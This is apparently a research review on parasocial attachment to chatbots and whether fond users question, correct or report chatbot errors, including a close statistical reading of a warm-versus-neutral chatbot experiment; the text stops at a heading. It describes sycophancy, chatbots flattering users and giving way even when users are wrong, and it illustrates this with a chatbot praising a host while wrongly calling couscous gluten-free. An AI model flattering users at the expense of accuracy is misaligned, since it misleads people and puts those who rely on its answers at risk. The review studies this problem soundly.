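# Parasocial attachment to chatbots and users' willingness to challenge them

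## What is a parasocial bond with a chatbot, and what counts as challenging one?

A parasocial bond is a feeling of closeness towards a figure who does not share it, as when a viewer comes to think of a newsreader as a friend. The social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described such bonds in 1956, with radio and television in mind. Researchers now apply the idea to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Chatbots make mistakes, and often only the user can notice them. A user who feels friendly towards a chatbot may be slower to notice its mistakes, or may notice them but not challenge them.

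For example, a woman who has chatted with the same chatbot most evenings for months might ask it whether she can serve couscous to a guest with coeliac disease, who must avoid gluten. The chatbot tells her she is a thoughtful host, says that couscous is naturally gluten-free, and wishes her a lovely evening. The answer is wrong because couscous is made from wheat, which she faintly remembers. She can accept the answer, check the packet, quietly cook rice instead, tell the chatbot it made a mistake, or press the thumbs-down button, which sends a complaint to the company that runs the chatbot.

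Whether her fondness for the chatbot changes which of these she does depends on what "fondness" means, and researchers have meant several things by it.

### What Horton and Wohl described

Horton and Wohl wrote about performers who address the audience as if each viewer could answer. They called the effect a "simulacrum of conversational give and take". The viewer feels that she knows a performer who has no idea she exists. She owes the performer nothing, since she can switch off whenever she likes. Horton and Wohl described the exchange as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Banks (2026) quotes this passage in *Ghosting the Machine* to argue that it does not fit chatbots at all.

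They observed broadcast personalities and ran no experiments. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, a university reference entry, gives the stock example of someone who has watched the same nightly newsreader for years. She answers him aloud, misses him when he is on holiday, and believes his version of events more readily than a stranger's. That last detail is the one that matters for the host and her couscous, but it is an illustration, not a finding.

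### Interaction, relationship, attachment, warmth

Parasocial interaction is the feeling, during an encounter, of being in a social exchange with a media figure or character. It can come and go within a single video clip. Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn published a scale for it in 2011, in which people who have just watched a performer rate six statements from 1 to 7. One statement, that the performer "knew I paid attention to him/her", appears in *Video-based cognitive-behavioral intervention for COVID-19 anxiety*, a trial of therapy by video.

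A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that persists between encounters, like that of a viewer who misses a newsreader who is away. A typical item on the 20-item Parasocial Interaction Scale, in the version in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence*, is "I think this person is like an old friend", which describes a relationship rather than an interaction. Researchers used the two terms interchangeably for years, according to *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*, and the scale dates from that period. It often measures general liking as well, according to *Connecting Generations in the Digital Age*. A high score on one of the field's standard scales may therefore mean that a person felt addressed by the performer, has a long-standing bond with them, or just likes them.

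Attachment is a narrower bond, in which a person seeks someone or something out for comfort and is distressed by its loss. Studies also measure it loosely. *How Do Comeback Korean Pop Performers Acquire Audience Empathetic Attachment*, a study of live-stream audiences, measures attachment with items such as the performer "is very dear to me". The researchers adapted their items from a scale of attachment to products and dropped one because it overlapped with their questions about parasocial interaction. None of the four remaining items mentions comfort or loss.

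Some questions about chatbots come closer to the definition. Rainie and Husser directed Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults who had used chatbots for social, emotional or recreational purposes. Of these, 51% agreed that talking to AI helped when they were stressed or upset, and 38% agreed that they would feel "personal loss" if they could no longer interact with it. Users faced such a loss in August 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew its model GPT-4o. So many complained that the company restored it for a time, as Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues recount in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025).

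Warmth, finally, is an impression of the speaker: that it is friendly and means well. Competence is the separate impression that it is able. Warmth needs no history and can form within one reply. The Elon survey has a usable question for it, whether AI "cares about my well-being", and 36% agreed. Twice as many, 71%, agreed that AI gives them good advice, so plenty of people rate the help highly without believing that anything cares about them. (These are poll questions, and nobody has validated them as scales.)

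A study that measures one of the four has not measured the others. An experiment that gives new users ten minutes with a chatty program can vary the program's warmth and may produce some parasocial interaction, but ten minutes is too short for a relationship to form. A survey of devoted users will find many relationships and attachments, but it cannot easily show whether these formed before or after the users got into the habit of believing the chatbot. The host in the kitchen has been talking to her chatbot for months, so results from ten-minute experiments apply to her only by inference.

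### Is "parasocial" the right word?

Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, argue that a user's bond with a chatbot can be parasocial. A chatbot writes "I", apologises, wishes the user well and opens its answers with "Certainly!", which makes its output look like one half of a conversation. The user fills in the context that the program lacks, reads a personality into its replies, and gives it a role such as assistant, friend or therapist. In their view, the apparent dialogue is two lines of one-way communication, one of which is a series of statistical functions. They also point out that a chatbot stays kind even to users who are rude to it. People choose whether to invest in one another, but a program that cannot withhold its kindness has not made that choice.

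Maeda and Quan-Haase distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on signs of competence or legitimacy, from affective trust, which rests on a sense of safety and dependability. They argue that friendly design builds affective trust and draws attention away from whether the content is true. One respondent to the Elon University survey expressed affective trust without mentioning accuracy: "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am." Maeda and Quan-Haase predict that users with this kind of trust may be less inclined to verify what the chatbot tells them. They ran no experiment to test this hypothesis. Their paper is an exploratory review that ends with a framework for others to test.

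Banks uses Horton and Wohl's criteria to argue that the word "parasocial" is inaccurate for chatbots. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, and the user's next message depends on the reply, so the exchange is not one-sided. Both parties steer it, so no performer controls it. Many chatbots adapt to the person they are talking to, and users make efforts and feel obligations that television never required of its viewers. Banks thinks people who call these relations parasocial really mean that they are unreal, and so confuse the structure of an exchange with the kind of thing the user is talking to.

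The crux is reciprocity. For Maeda and Quan-Haase, genuine reciprocity needs a party that communicates with intent. Banks asks only for conditional exchanges in which each side's behaviour depends on the other's, with no requirement of intention, humanity or symmetry, and defends this against three objections:

- The relation is lopsided, since a chatbot cannot decline to answer. Banks replies that the relation of parent and child is lopsided too, and is still social.
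- The user is taking part in a fiction. Banks replies that users know they are talking to a machine. The interviews by Manoli and colleagues support this: heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.
- The user projects feelings onto something that has none. Banks replies that people do this with their dogs, and that by such a standard nearly every relationship would be parasocial.

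Banks's definition is very thin. A chess program's moves depend on its opponent's, but few people would say that it reciprocates in any interesting sense. Still, Banks is right that a chatbot responds to its user, which is what matters most here. The question of whether fondness keeps people from correcting a chatbot arises only because the chatbot can take in a correction and change its next sentence, whereas nobody can correct a newsreader through the screen.

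Researchers who use a parasocial scale designed for television viewers unchanged on chatbot users will also have trouble telling illusions from accurate descriptions. A viewer who feels that the performer knew she was paying attention is reporting an illusion, but a chatbot user who says the same may be fairly describing software that processes every word she types.

Maeda and Quan-Haase are right about what each side has at stake. A human friend who says that couscous is fine stands to lose something if the guest falls ill, so the friend's reassurance is at least a little evidence that it is fine. The chatbot's reassuring tone comes from its training and its persona, the consistent character, tone and manner that a developer gives it. The tone can be just as reassuring when the answer is wrong. Banks's comparison with parents and children shows that unequal relations can be social, but it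 does not show that warmth within them is a reason to believe anyone.

"Parasocial" is now a common term in research on chatbots, and this report uses it only for the user's side of the relationship. Parasocial interaction is the feeling of being in a social exchange with a chatbot. A parasocial relationship is a lasting bond that is one-sided in the sense that only the user has anything at stake. Neither term implies that the user is deluded or that the chatbot does not reply.

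### Five steps in challenging an answer

"Challenging" a chatbot is no more a single thing than liking one is. The host's choices in the kitchen correspond to five steps.

| Step | What the host does | Where a researcher could see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspecting an error | Wonders whether couscous is wheat | Her rating of how likely the answer is to be right |
| Checking | Reads the packet or searches the web | Clicks, searches, time spent |
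| Disagreeing privately | Concludes that the chatbot is wrong and cooks rice | Her final answer or choice |
| Correcting | Tells the chatbot that couscous contains wheat | The transcript |
| Reporting | Presses thumbs-down or writes to the company | The developer's records |

People skip steps. Someone who knows her grains disagrees without checking, and someone in a hurry presses thumbs-down without a word to the chatbot. A friendly feeling could also act on one step and leave the others alone. The host might read the packet as carefully as anybody and then say nothing, because correcting something that has just called her thoughtful feels rude. (Psychologists have several accounts of why liking might soften criticism, and they do not all predict trouble at the same step.)

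This makes silence hard to interpret. If fond users correct a chatbot less often than indifferent ones, they may be holding back, or they may not have noticed the error. To tell which, a researcher has to count how many of the users who noticed the error spoke up. Total corrections or thumbs-down clicks alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Scrutiny, which includes the first two steps, means checking an answer or weighing it critically before accepting it. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The host overrelies if she serves the couscous. If she quietly cooks rice instead, she avoids overreliance and her guest is safe, but the company doesn't learn about the error, and the next person to ask may get the same answer.

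Developers may use ordinary users' ratings, reactions and comments to train a model. One way is to use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer and then scores the first model's answers during training. If the host suspects nothing, enjoys the compliment and presses thumbs-up, her click counts in favour of an answer that could make her guest ill.

Training that rewards what users like can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is a fault in the model, while overreliance is a fault in how people use it, and each makes the other worse. Sycophancy also means that correcting a chatbot doesn't show who is right, because it will apologise and give way even when the user is mistaken. In the Elon University survey, 35% said that their AI at times agrees with them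 too much, but Rainie and Husser did not ask whether any of them had told it so.

### How many people use chatbots for company

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. In the same survey, 10% said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

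Other surveys report much larger numbers, mostly because they count different things. Elon University classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", meaning they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, ranging from romantic chat to amusing themselves. Two thirds of this group had used one for entertainment. Only 20% had turned to one when lonely, or about 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's 4%. The 38% who had asked for advice on personal matters make up about 10% of online adults, again close to Pew. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in May, found that 35% had tried such an app, including 10% who had used one exactly once, and that 8% were frequent users.

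Figures for teenagers diverge even more. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 72% of American teenagers interacted with an "AI companion" in the spring of 2025. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Part of the difference may come from how people use companion platforms. Kieserman and colleagues studied Character.AI, where users build and share their own characters, and found that many people were there for romantic role-play and storytelling rather than companionship, so having opened such an app is weak evidence of a bond.

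Even the share of people who see AI as a friend depends on how the question is worded. Rainie and Husser asked the same 1,000 people in three ways. When the alternatives were "just a tool" and "mostly a tool", 17% said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Asked outright whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. When asked whether they thought of their interactions with AI as "a kind of friendship", 42% agreed. A researcher comparing people who see the chatbot as a friend with everybody else could therefore more than double the size of the first group by rewording the question.

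Companion users also ask chatbots about facts. Companion chatbots are built for a lasting relationship, but Manoli and colleagues found people using one of them, Replika, as a writing assistant. They also found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, though its maker presents it mainly as a tool. Of the companion users in Elon's survey, 72% had also used chatbots for research or to verify information, and 46% placed "complete" or "a lot" of trust in what AI told them.

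Rainie and Husser's tables break down trust and friendship by how often people use AI. Among daily users, 66% trusted its information and advice completely or quite a lot, and 60% thought of their interactions as a kind of friendship. Among those who used it a few times a year, a group of only about 80 people, the figures were 11% and 19%. Friendship and trust both rise with use, but a person may talk to a chatbot every day because its answers have been good.

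## Why might liking a speaker make people less critical of it?

Surveys cannot show whether people trust a chatbot because they like it, but older research in psychology and communication suggests that liking could lead to trust. Researchers studied television audiences, dating couples, students rating a lecturer and people with bad news to deliver. Their explanations differ on where liking interferes between suspecting an error and reporting it, and some predict that it doesn't interfere at all.

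### Arguing back less

People often object in their heads to claims they hear. Researchers on persuasion call this counterarguing, which Michael Slater and Donna Rouner defined as having thoughts that "dispute or are inconsistent with the persuasive argument". The host who asked about couscous is counterarguing if she reads that it is gluten-free and thinks, "But isn't it wheat?"

In 2008 the communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé proposed a model of how entertainment overcomes resistance to persuasion. It focused on television dramas that carry a health message, such as a hospital series with a breast cancer storyline. In the model, a viewer who feels a bond with a character sees the character as something like a peer. Advice from a peer sounds less like an order, so the viewer feels less reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom. The viewer may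 also stop suspecting that anyone is trying to persuade them, and so have less reason to look for flaws in the message.

Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010), in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, tested much of the model on 367 students. Each student watched half an hour of television about teenage pregnancy, either an episode of the drama *The OC* or a news feature about real teenage parents. Among drama viewers, those who felt a stronger bond with the characters showed less reactance. The bond's correlation with counterarguing was weak (−0.13) and could have been due to chance, though viewers who imagined themselves as a character did counterargue less. Among news feature viewers, the predicted link between the bond and reactance did not appear, although they felt closer to the real teenagers than drama viewers did to the fictional ones. The news feature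 is the better comparison for chatbots, because a chatbot answering a question tells no story and offers nobody to identify with.

A smaller experiment separated the feeling of being in an interaction from the lasting bond. Tukachinsky and Sangalang (2016), in *The Effect of Relational and Interactive Aspects of Parasocial Experiences on Attitudes*, showed 96 students an appeal to donate jeans to homeless young people. Some saw Chace Crawford, a star of *Gossip Girl*, and others saw an unknown actor who resembled him. The speaker either looked into the camera and introduced himself or spoke over a photograph in which he looked away.

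Viewers who felt that the speaker was talking to them argued back more, but mainly when their bond with him was weak. Among those viewers, each extra point of felt interaction on a seven-point scale was associated with about 0.6 of a point more counterarguing. Among viewers with a stronger bond, the figure was close to zero. Tukachinsky and Sangalang suggest that viewers who feel drawn into a conversation also talk back, and that an existing friendship makes the conversation less argumentative. Neither feeling had any detectable effect on attitudes to homelessness. The analysis used the feelings viewers reported, not which version they saw, so some other difference between the viewers could have produced the pattern.

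A chatbot addresses its user far more directly than an actor in an advertisement can. If the pattern holds for chatbots, new users, who have no bond yet, might argue back more with a chatty program, while people who have talked to it for months might not. A ten-minute experiment on newcomers could therefore find no loss of scrutiny, or even a gain, but that result wouldn't necessarily apply to long-term users.

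The size of the effect is unclear from meta-analyses. One from 2013, cited by Tukachinsky and Sangalang, found that parasocial bonds had a small average effect on persuasion and related outcomes, not significantly different from zero. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled four decades of research and found a strong correlation between parasocial relationships and persuasion. But parasocial relationships also correlate strongly with feeling similar to the figure, and people tend to agree with those who resemble them whether or not they feel a bond. The closest estimate for resistance itself comes from Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*. Across 25 studies, people who were more engaged with a story resisted its message slightly less. The correlation was −0.13, which accounts for under 2% of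 the variation in resistance.

Research on social media influencers suggests that a bond may change how people judge a persuasive attempt more than whether they recognise it. In the earlier studies reviewed in *Beyond likes* (Breves, Liebers and colleagues, 2025), followers with a strong bond were about as likely as others to recognise a persuasive attempt, but they judged it more kindly, crediting the influencer with good motives, such as really using the product. Followers choose whom to follow, so some of this kindness may have been there from the start. The paper's own experiment, on 220 German social media users, tested whether influencers whom participants could fall for romantically were more persuasive still. It found no direct effect on critical judgement or intentions to buy, only an indirect one through feelings of emotional love.

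If the influencer research also applies to chatbots, a user who likes a chatbot would give a specific answer from it the benefit of the doubt, even though she knows that chatbots make mistakes. Asking her whether AI can be wrong would not reveal this leniency.

### Assuming that a friend tells the truth

In 1986, Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that people get worse at spotting lies as they get closer to the liar. In their account, closeness makes people confident that they can read their partner. This confidence strengthens their truth bias, the tendency to judge most of what someone says as truthful, which makes them miss lies. Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues (2016) report in *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* that a later study of romantic couples supported this explanation.

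Strangers show a truth bias too. Levine (2021), who worked with McCornack on the early experiments, argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, because doubt takes effort and most talk is honest. In one of the early experiments, warning people that they might hear lies reduced the bias but did not remove it. Many chatbots display a similar warning under the text box that the program can make mistakes, but a user who sees it every day may well stop reading it.

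Truth bias is a listener's tendency to take statements at face value, so it exposes them to mistakes as much as to lies. A host with this bias can be misled by a chatbot that is wrong about couscous, even if the chatbot isn't lying.

The evidence on friends is more mixed than the 1986 theory suggests. DePaulo and Kashy had 77 students and 70 other people keep a diary of their lies for a week, and found that lies told to people they were closer to were discovered more often. That could be because friends share acquaintances and have more chances to find out. Morris and colleagues tested detection directly in 45 pairs of students who had been friends for about a month. One friend in each pair watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips, sometimes showing real reactions and sometimes faking them, and the other tried to guess the true emotion from a video of those reactions. The guessers did better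 with their friend than with a stranger, and among close friends this advantage had grown five months later.

Morris and colleagues also had the guessers judge the old videos a second time, to test whether they had become more perceptive. The guessers did not do much better on them, so most of the improvement had come from the friends on the screen, whose expressions had become easier for the guessers to read. This is unlikely to happen with a chatbot, because its tone does not reveal more of its errors as a user gets to know it. After months of chats, a user may feel as confident as a close friend would without having become as accurate.

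Some falsehoods are pleasant to believe. In diary data that Morris and colleagues cite, 44% of lies told to friends served to protect the friend's feelings or cheer them up, and another 19% served to avoid conflict and keep the friendship going. Listeners have little reason to question these lies. A chatbot answer that opens by calling the user thoughtful gives the user a similar reason to accept the whole answer.

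According to Levine, people detect lies better by attending to what a speaker says than to demeanour, which is a poor guide to honesty. They do fairly well when they can judge a statement's plausibility against what they know and look up the facts. The host's faint memory about wheat is therefore more useful to her than any impression of the chatbot, provided that something prompts her to use it.

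### Taking warmth for competence

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with a college lecturer who spoke with a Belgian accent and acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. They did not think that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. This is a halo effect, in which one good impression influences judgements of unrelated qualities.

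Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, apply the halo effect to chatbots, arguing that a user who finds the program polite or fluent also assumes it is accurate. Their position paper has no new data, and the 1977 experiment supports the claim less directly than it seems to, because Nisbett and Wilson's students rated things that have no right answer. Whether the effect holds for checkable facts probably depends on what else the user knows. Someone who knows nothing about grains has only her impression of the speaker, while a baker can use her own knowledge.

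The halo effect and truth bias are easily confused because both predict that the host will not check the chatbot's cooking advice against the packet. Truth bias, in McCornack and Parks's sense, concerns the speaker's honesty and grows with closeness, while a halo concerns the speaker's ability and can form within one friendly reply. A host who believes her chatbot would never mislead her but thinks it a hopeless cook has the truth bias without the halo, and she will check the packet.

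### Sparing the other's feelings

In the accounts above, the fond user fails to see the error or doesn't look for it, but she may also see it and keep quiet. Something similar may happen in lie-detection studies, where people correctly identify 61% of truths but only 48% of lies (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016). Participants have to say outright whether they heard a lie, and ten Brinke and colleagues argue that claiming to have witnessed one has negative social consequences. Some of the apparent bias toward believing others may therefore be reluctance to accuse them.

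Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out the best-known theory of such reluctance in 1978. Everyone, they argued, has "face", a public self-image with two sides: a wish for approval and a wish to be left unimpeded. Criticism threatens the hearer's wish for approval. Before speaking, people estimate how heavy the threat is:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

Here *W* is the weight of the threat, *D* the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* how serious an imposition this kind of remark is in their culture. As *W* rises, the speaker moves from a blunt statement ("Couscous is wheat") to a softened one, then to a hint ("Are you sure about the couscous?"). When *W* is highest, the speaker says nothing. A researcher who searches transcripts only for plain contradictions will miss the hints.

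The formula implies that users should be more willing to correct a friendly chatbot, although people often cite the theory as a reason they would be too polite to do so. Closeness lowers *D*, so friends should be blunter with each other than strangers are. A chatbot also has little power over its user, so *P* is close to zero. To predict that fondness makes people hold back criticism, one has to add an assumption that isn't in the formula, that hurting someone is more unpleasant the more one likes them.

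In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed that people are readier to pass on good news than bad. They named this the MUM effect, for keeping *m*um about *u*ndesirable *m*essages. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) calls the finding robust. Rosen and Tesser wanted to show that the badness of the news was enough by itself to make people reluctant. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they therefore designed the experiment to exclude other influences, including any present or expected relationship between the two people. Their result shows that bad news is awkward to deliver, but not whether fondness for the recipient makes it more awkward.

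*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a field experiment in five European cities. Researchers left postcards on public transport as if they had been lost, each with a favourable or unfavourable message for the addressee. When the message was important, finders in every city except Madrid sent on more of the favourable cards than the unfavourable ones, even though they had no relationship with the addressee to protect.

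Dibble points out that people could keep quiet out of concern for the other person's feelings or for how they themselves come across. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* compared the delivery of good and bad news to people who had made contact face to face, by text message or by email. The 309 participants were most reluctant when the news was bad, and the channel made no difference. The pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good. Typing instead of talking may therefore do little to make people more candid. But fear of distressing someone should depend on believing that they can be distressed, and it is far from clear that users believe this of a chatbot.

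Whatever the motive, politeness affects whether the host corrects the chatbot. It gives her no reason to skip reading the packet or to serve the couscous. Unless pressing the thumbs-down button feels to her like telling on a friend, politeness also gives her little reason to avoid it, since the complaint goes to the company and need not reach the chatbot.

### Reasons to expect more criticism

Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory from the late 1970s, at first to explain how people react to someone who stands too close. When a speaker behaves in a way people don't expect, they pay more attention to the speaker, and they judge the breach partly by how much they value the speaker. If the breach is ambiguous, they interpret it more kindly when they like the speaker. A clear failure leaves no room for a kinder interpretation, and it looks worse when people expected more. A user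 might therefore judge an obvious mistake more harshly when it comes from a chatbot they love than from one they feel indifferent about.

A friendly persona leads people to expect friendliness, and a chatbot can be wrong about couscous and still be friendly. The error disappoints the host only if she has also come to think the chatbot is competent, either through a halo effect or after months of good answers. The nearest evidence from parasocial research concerns sincerity. *Study: Ads erode creator influence*, published by MediaCat, describes a survey of 303 American Instagram users which found that commercial content weakens followers' bonds with influencers. That would fit followers who expected sincerity and were disappointed to be sold to, but it is only one survey and it didn't examine factual mistakes. Experiments in which users see a chatbot fail are a more direct test.

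A secure relationship could also make disagreement easier, as Brown and Levinson's *D* (social distance) implies. DePaulo and Kashy's diarists told fewer lies per conversation to the people they felt closer to, and felt worse about the ones they told. But when they did lie to friends, the lies were more often altruistic than self-serving, told where the truth might have hurt. Gulati and Oliver note that a text chat has no face or gaze, which makes users less self-conscious. They take this as a reason why people trust chatbots too readily, but a user who doesn't feel judged may also find it easier to say "that's wrong".

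A program has no feelings to hurt, and even devoted users, like those Manoli and colleagues interviewed, tend to say they know they are talking to a machine. If people withhold bad news out of concern for the recipient, these users should correct a chatbot more freely than they would a friend. But knowing it is a machine may not change how they treat it, since experiments have found that people are polite even to ordinary computers.

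### Telling the accounts apart

The predictions below are for a user who is fond of her chatbot, compared with one who is indifferent to it.

| Account | Step affected | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less counterarguing | Suspecting | Fewer objections come to mind, mainly in long-standing users |
| Truth bias | Suspecting, checking | Belief by default, stronger as the bond grows |
| Halo effect | Suspecting, checking | Higher ratings of ability from the first warm reply, and less checking |
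| Face and bad news | Correcting | She notices as many errors but hints or keeps quiet |
| Expectancy violation | Correcting, reporting | Harsher criticism once an error is plain |
| Safe relationship | Correcting | Earlier and blunter correction |
| No feelings to hurt | Correcting | No reluctance, if she believes that nothing can be hurt |

The most useful test would be to ask users privately, outside the chat, whether each answer was right. If users who like the chatbot are merely being polite, they will judge the answers as well as anyone else and differ only in what they type to the chatbot. If their private judgments are already worse, politeness is not the main problem.

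People need something to argue with before they can counterargue, so counterarguing should matter most where the user already has a contrary belief, like the host's belief about wheat. Truth bias and halo effects should matter just as much for claims on which the user has no opinion.

A researcher could separate truth bias from a halo effect by asking people about a chatbot's honesty and ability separately, and by assigning them a warm or a neutral chatbot and following them for months. A halo effect should appear in the first session, and truth bias should grow over time. The researcher could also tell participants that one of the next five answers contains a mistake. If fond users then find the mistake as often as the others do, they already had the knowledge to catch it and only lacked a reason to doubt the chatbot.

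If users hold back criticism because they don't want to hurt the chatbot, those who are convinced it feels nothing should hold back less. If they don't, habit is a better explanation than concern for its feelings.

The expectancy violation account predicts that fond users will object less than indifferent ones to subtle errors, which leave room for a charitable interpretation, but more to glaring errors. The other accounts don't predict this reversal. An experiment would need to include both kinds of error to detect it.

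## Do people check a friendly chatbot less, or agree with it more?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) randomly assigned people a warm or a neutral chatbot to help them answer questions. They logged the web pages people opened and compared their answers with the chatbot's. Warmth made no clear difference to checking, but people agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. Most other experiments on friendly chatbots have measured trust, resistance or willingness to take advice, and their results are less clear.

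### Who checked

The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. One asked which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is the Champawat tigress, but chatbots sometimes answer with the *Anopheles* mosquito. Each question appeared with the chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot was right on three questions, which varied at random, and wrong on the other three.

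The researchers made the warm version by having a model rewrite the neutral answers, so the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants got praise and enthusiasm along with friendliness, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other site, including another chatbot. A browser extension logged the sites they visited. These logs are better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they looked anything up, as Kim and colleagues did in an earlier experiment on medical questions.

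Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people opened an ordinary website (not an AI tool) for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who said they trusted chatbots in general checked much less.

Yazan and colleagues used three regression models to predict whether a participant would message the chatbot, open another AI tool or open an ordinary website. Warmth predicted none of these (p = .39, .75 and .50), but the estimates are very imprecise. For ordinary websites, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 90% reduction in the odds of opening one to a tripling of those odds. Nearly three quarters of participants either always or never opened a website, which leaves few people whose behaviour a friendly tone could have changed. The experiment therefore can't rule out a large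 effect in either direction.

Opening a page also doesn't guarantee that someone weighs what it says. Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, though those who consulted more AI sources were. Someone could search as often as others and still interpret the results in the friendly chatbot's favour.

The set-up may have encouraged checking in both groups. A search button sat below the chatbot on every page. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

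Chatbots may reduce checking whatever their tone. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to an AI checked less, and answered less accurately, than people without one. If a fluent answer already stops many people from looking further, a few emojis may not add much.

### How much more they agreed

When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm version were more likely to choose its answer. The estimated effect was 0.72 in log-odds (standard error 0.33, p = .030). The odds of agreeing are the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of not agreeing, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. To turn an effect in log-odds into percentages, one needs a baseline, which in this model is −0.60 for the neutral chatbot:

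- **Neutral:** the odds are exp(−0.60) ≈ 0.55, so the probability of agreeing is 0.55 / 1.55 ≈ 35%.
- **Warm:** the odds are 0.55 × exp(0.72) ≈ 1.13, so the probability is 1.13 / 2.13 ≈ 53%.

For a typical participant facing a typical question, the chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer and raised the probability by 18 percentage points. The average increase across everyone is smaller, because some people would agree or disagree with the chatbot whatever its tone. A standard approximation puts that average at about 13 points, from 39% to 52%.

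The size of the effect is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 1.37. At the same baseline of 35%, the true figure for the warm chatbot could be anywhere from 37%, a negligible increase, to 68%, a large one.

### Is it only wrong answers?

Yazan and colleagues think a chatbot's warmth is harmful when people are unsure. They argue that when the chatbot's wrong answer conflicts with what people find elsewhere, a friendly tone makes them favour its answer without noticing. They present this as an effect on agreement with incorrect answers.

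Yazan and colleagues' data don't show that warmth matters more for wrong answers than for correct ones. The effect of warmth was 0.66 for correct answers (standard error 0.35, p = .057), almost the same as for wrong ones. The effect for wrong answers falls just inside the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p below .05) and the effect for correct answers just outside it, but the two differ by only 0.06, far less than either standard error. Yazan and colleagues do not report a direct test of that difference, which would be needed to show that it is real.

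They hypothesized that warmth increases agreement in general. In the most direct test, a model covering all six questions, the effect was 0.47 (p = .077). Of the nine models they report that include warmth, only the one for agreement with wrong answers gave a p-value below .05. The data are consistent with people generally agreeing more with a friendly chatbot, whether it is right or wrong, but they are not strong evidence even for that.

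A general tendency to agree more with a warm chatbot could still raise agreement by more percentage points on wrong answers than on correct ones, even if users weren't especially uncertain. At the model's baseline, people agreed with about 75% of the neutral chatbot's correct answers and about 85% of the warm chatbot's. That 10-point increase compares with 18 points for wrong answers, although the effects are nearly equal in log-odds, because agreement with correct answers had less room to rise.

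The extra agreement did not clearly reduce people's accuracy. When the chatbot was wrong, the effect of warmth on accuracy was −0.29 (p = .347), and over all six questions it was slightly positive (0.18, p = .225). This may be partly because each question had four options. Someone who switches from another wrong animal to the chatbot's wrong answer, the mosquito, is no less accurate. On a typical question, only about 15% of people found the right answer after the chatbot had given a wrong one, so many who resisted the chatbot were wrong anyway. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise, so it doesn't rule out a real loss.

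The statistical controls are another reason for caution. The models adjust for how much participants trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers. If a warm tone makes a chatbot seem more capable, adjusting for these ratings removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The adjustment could also bias the estimate in the other direction. A plain comparison of the two randomly assigned groups would be easier to interpret.

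Participants' own explanations provide little evidence of whether the chatbot's warmth affected their trust. Only seven of the 199 mentioned its manner when asked how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of those held it against the chatbot. One called it "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues take the fact that the rest didn't mention it as a sign that warmth affects people without their noticing. That would fit the students who denied that a lecturer's warmth had affected their ratings of him, but people would also not mention warmth if it had no effect.

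### Following a friendly adviser

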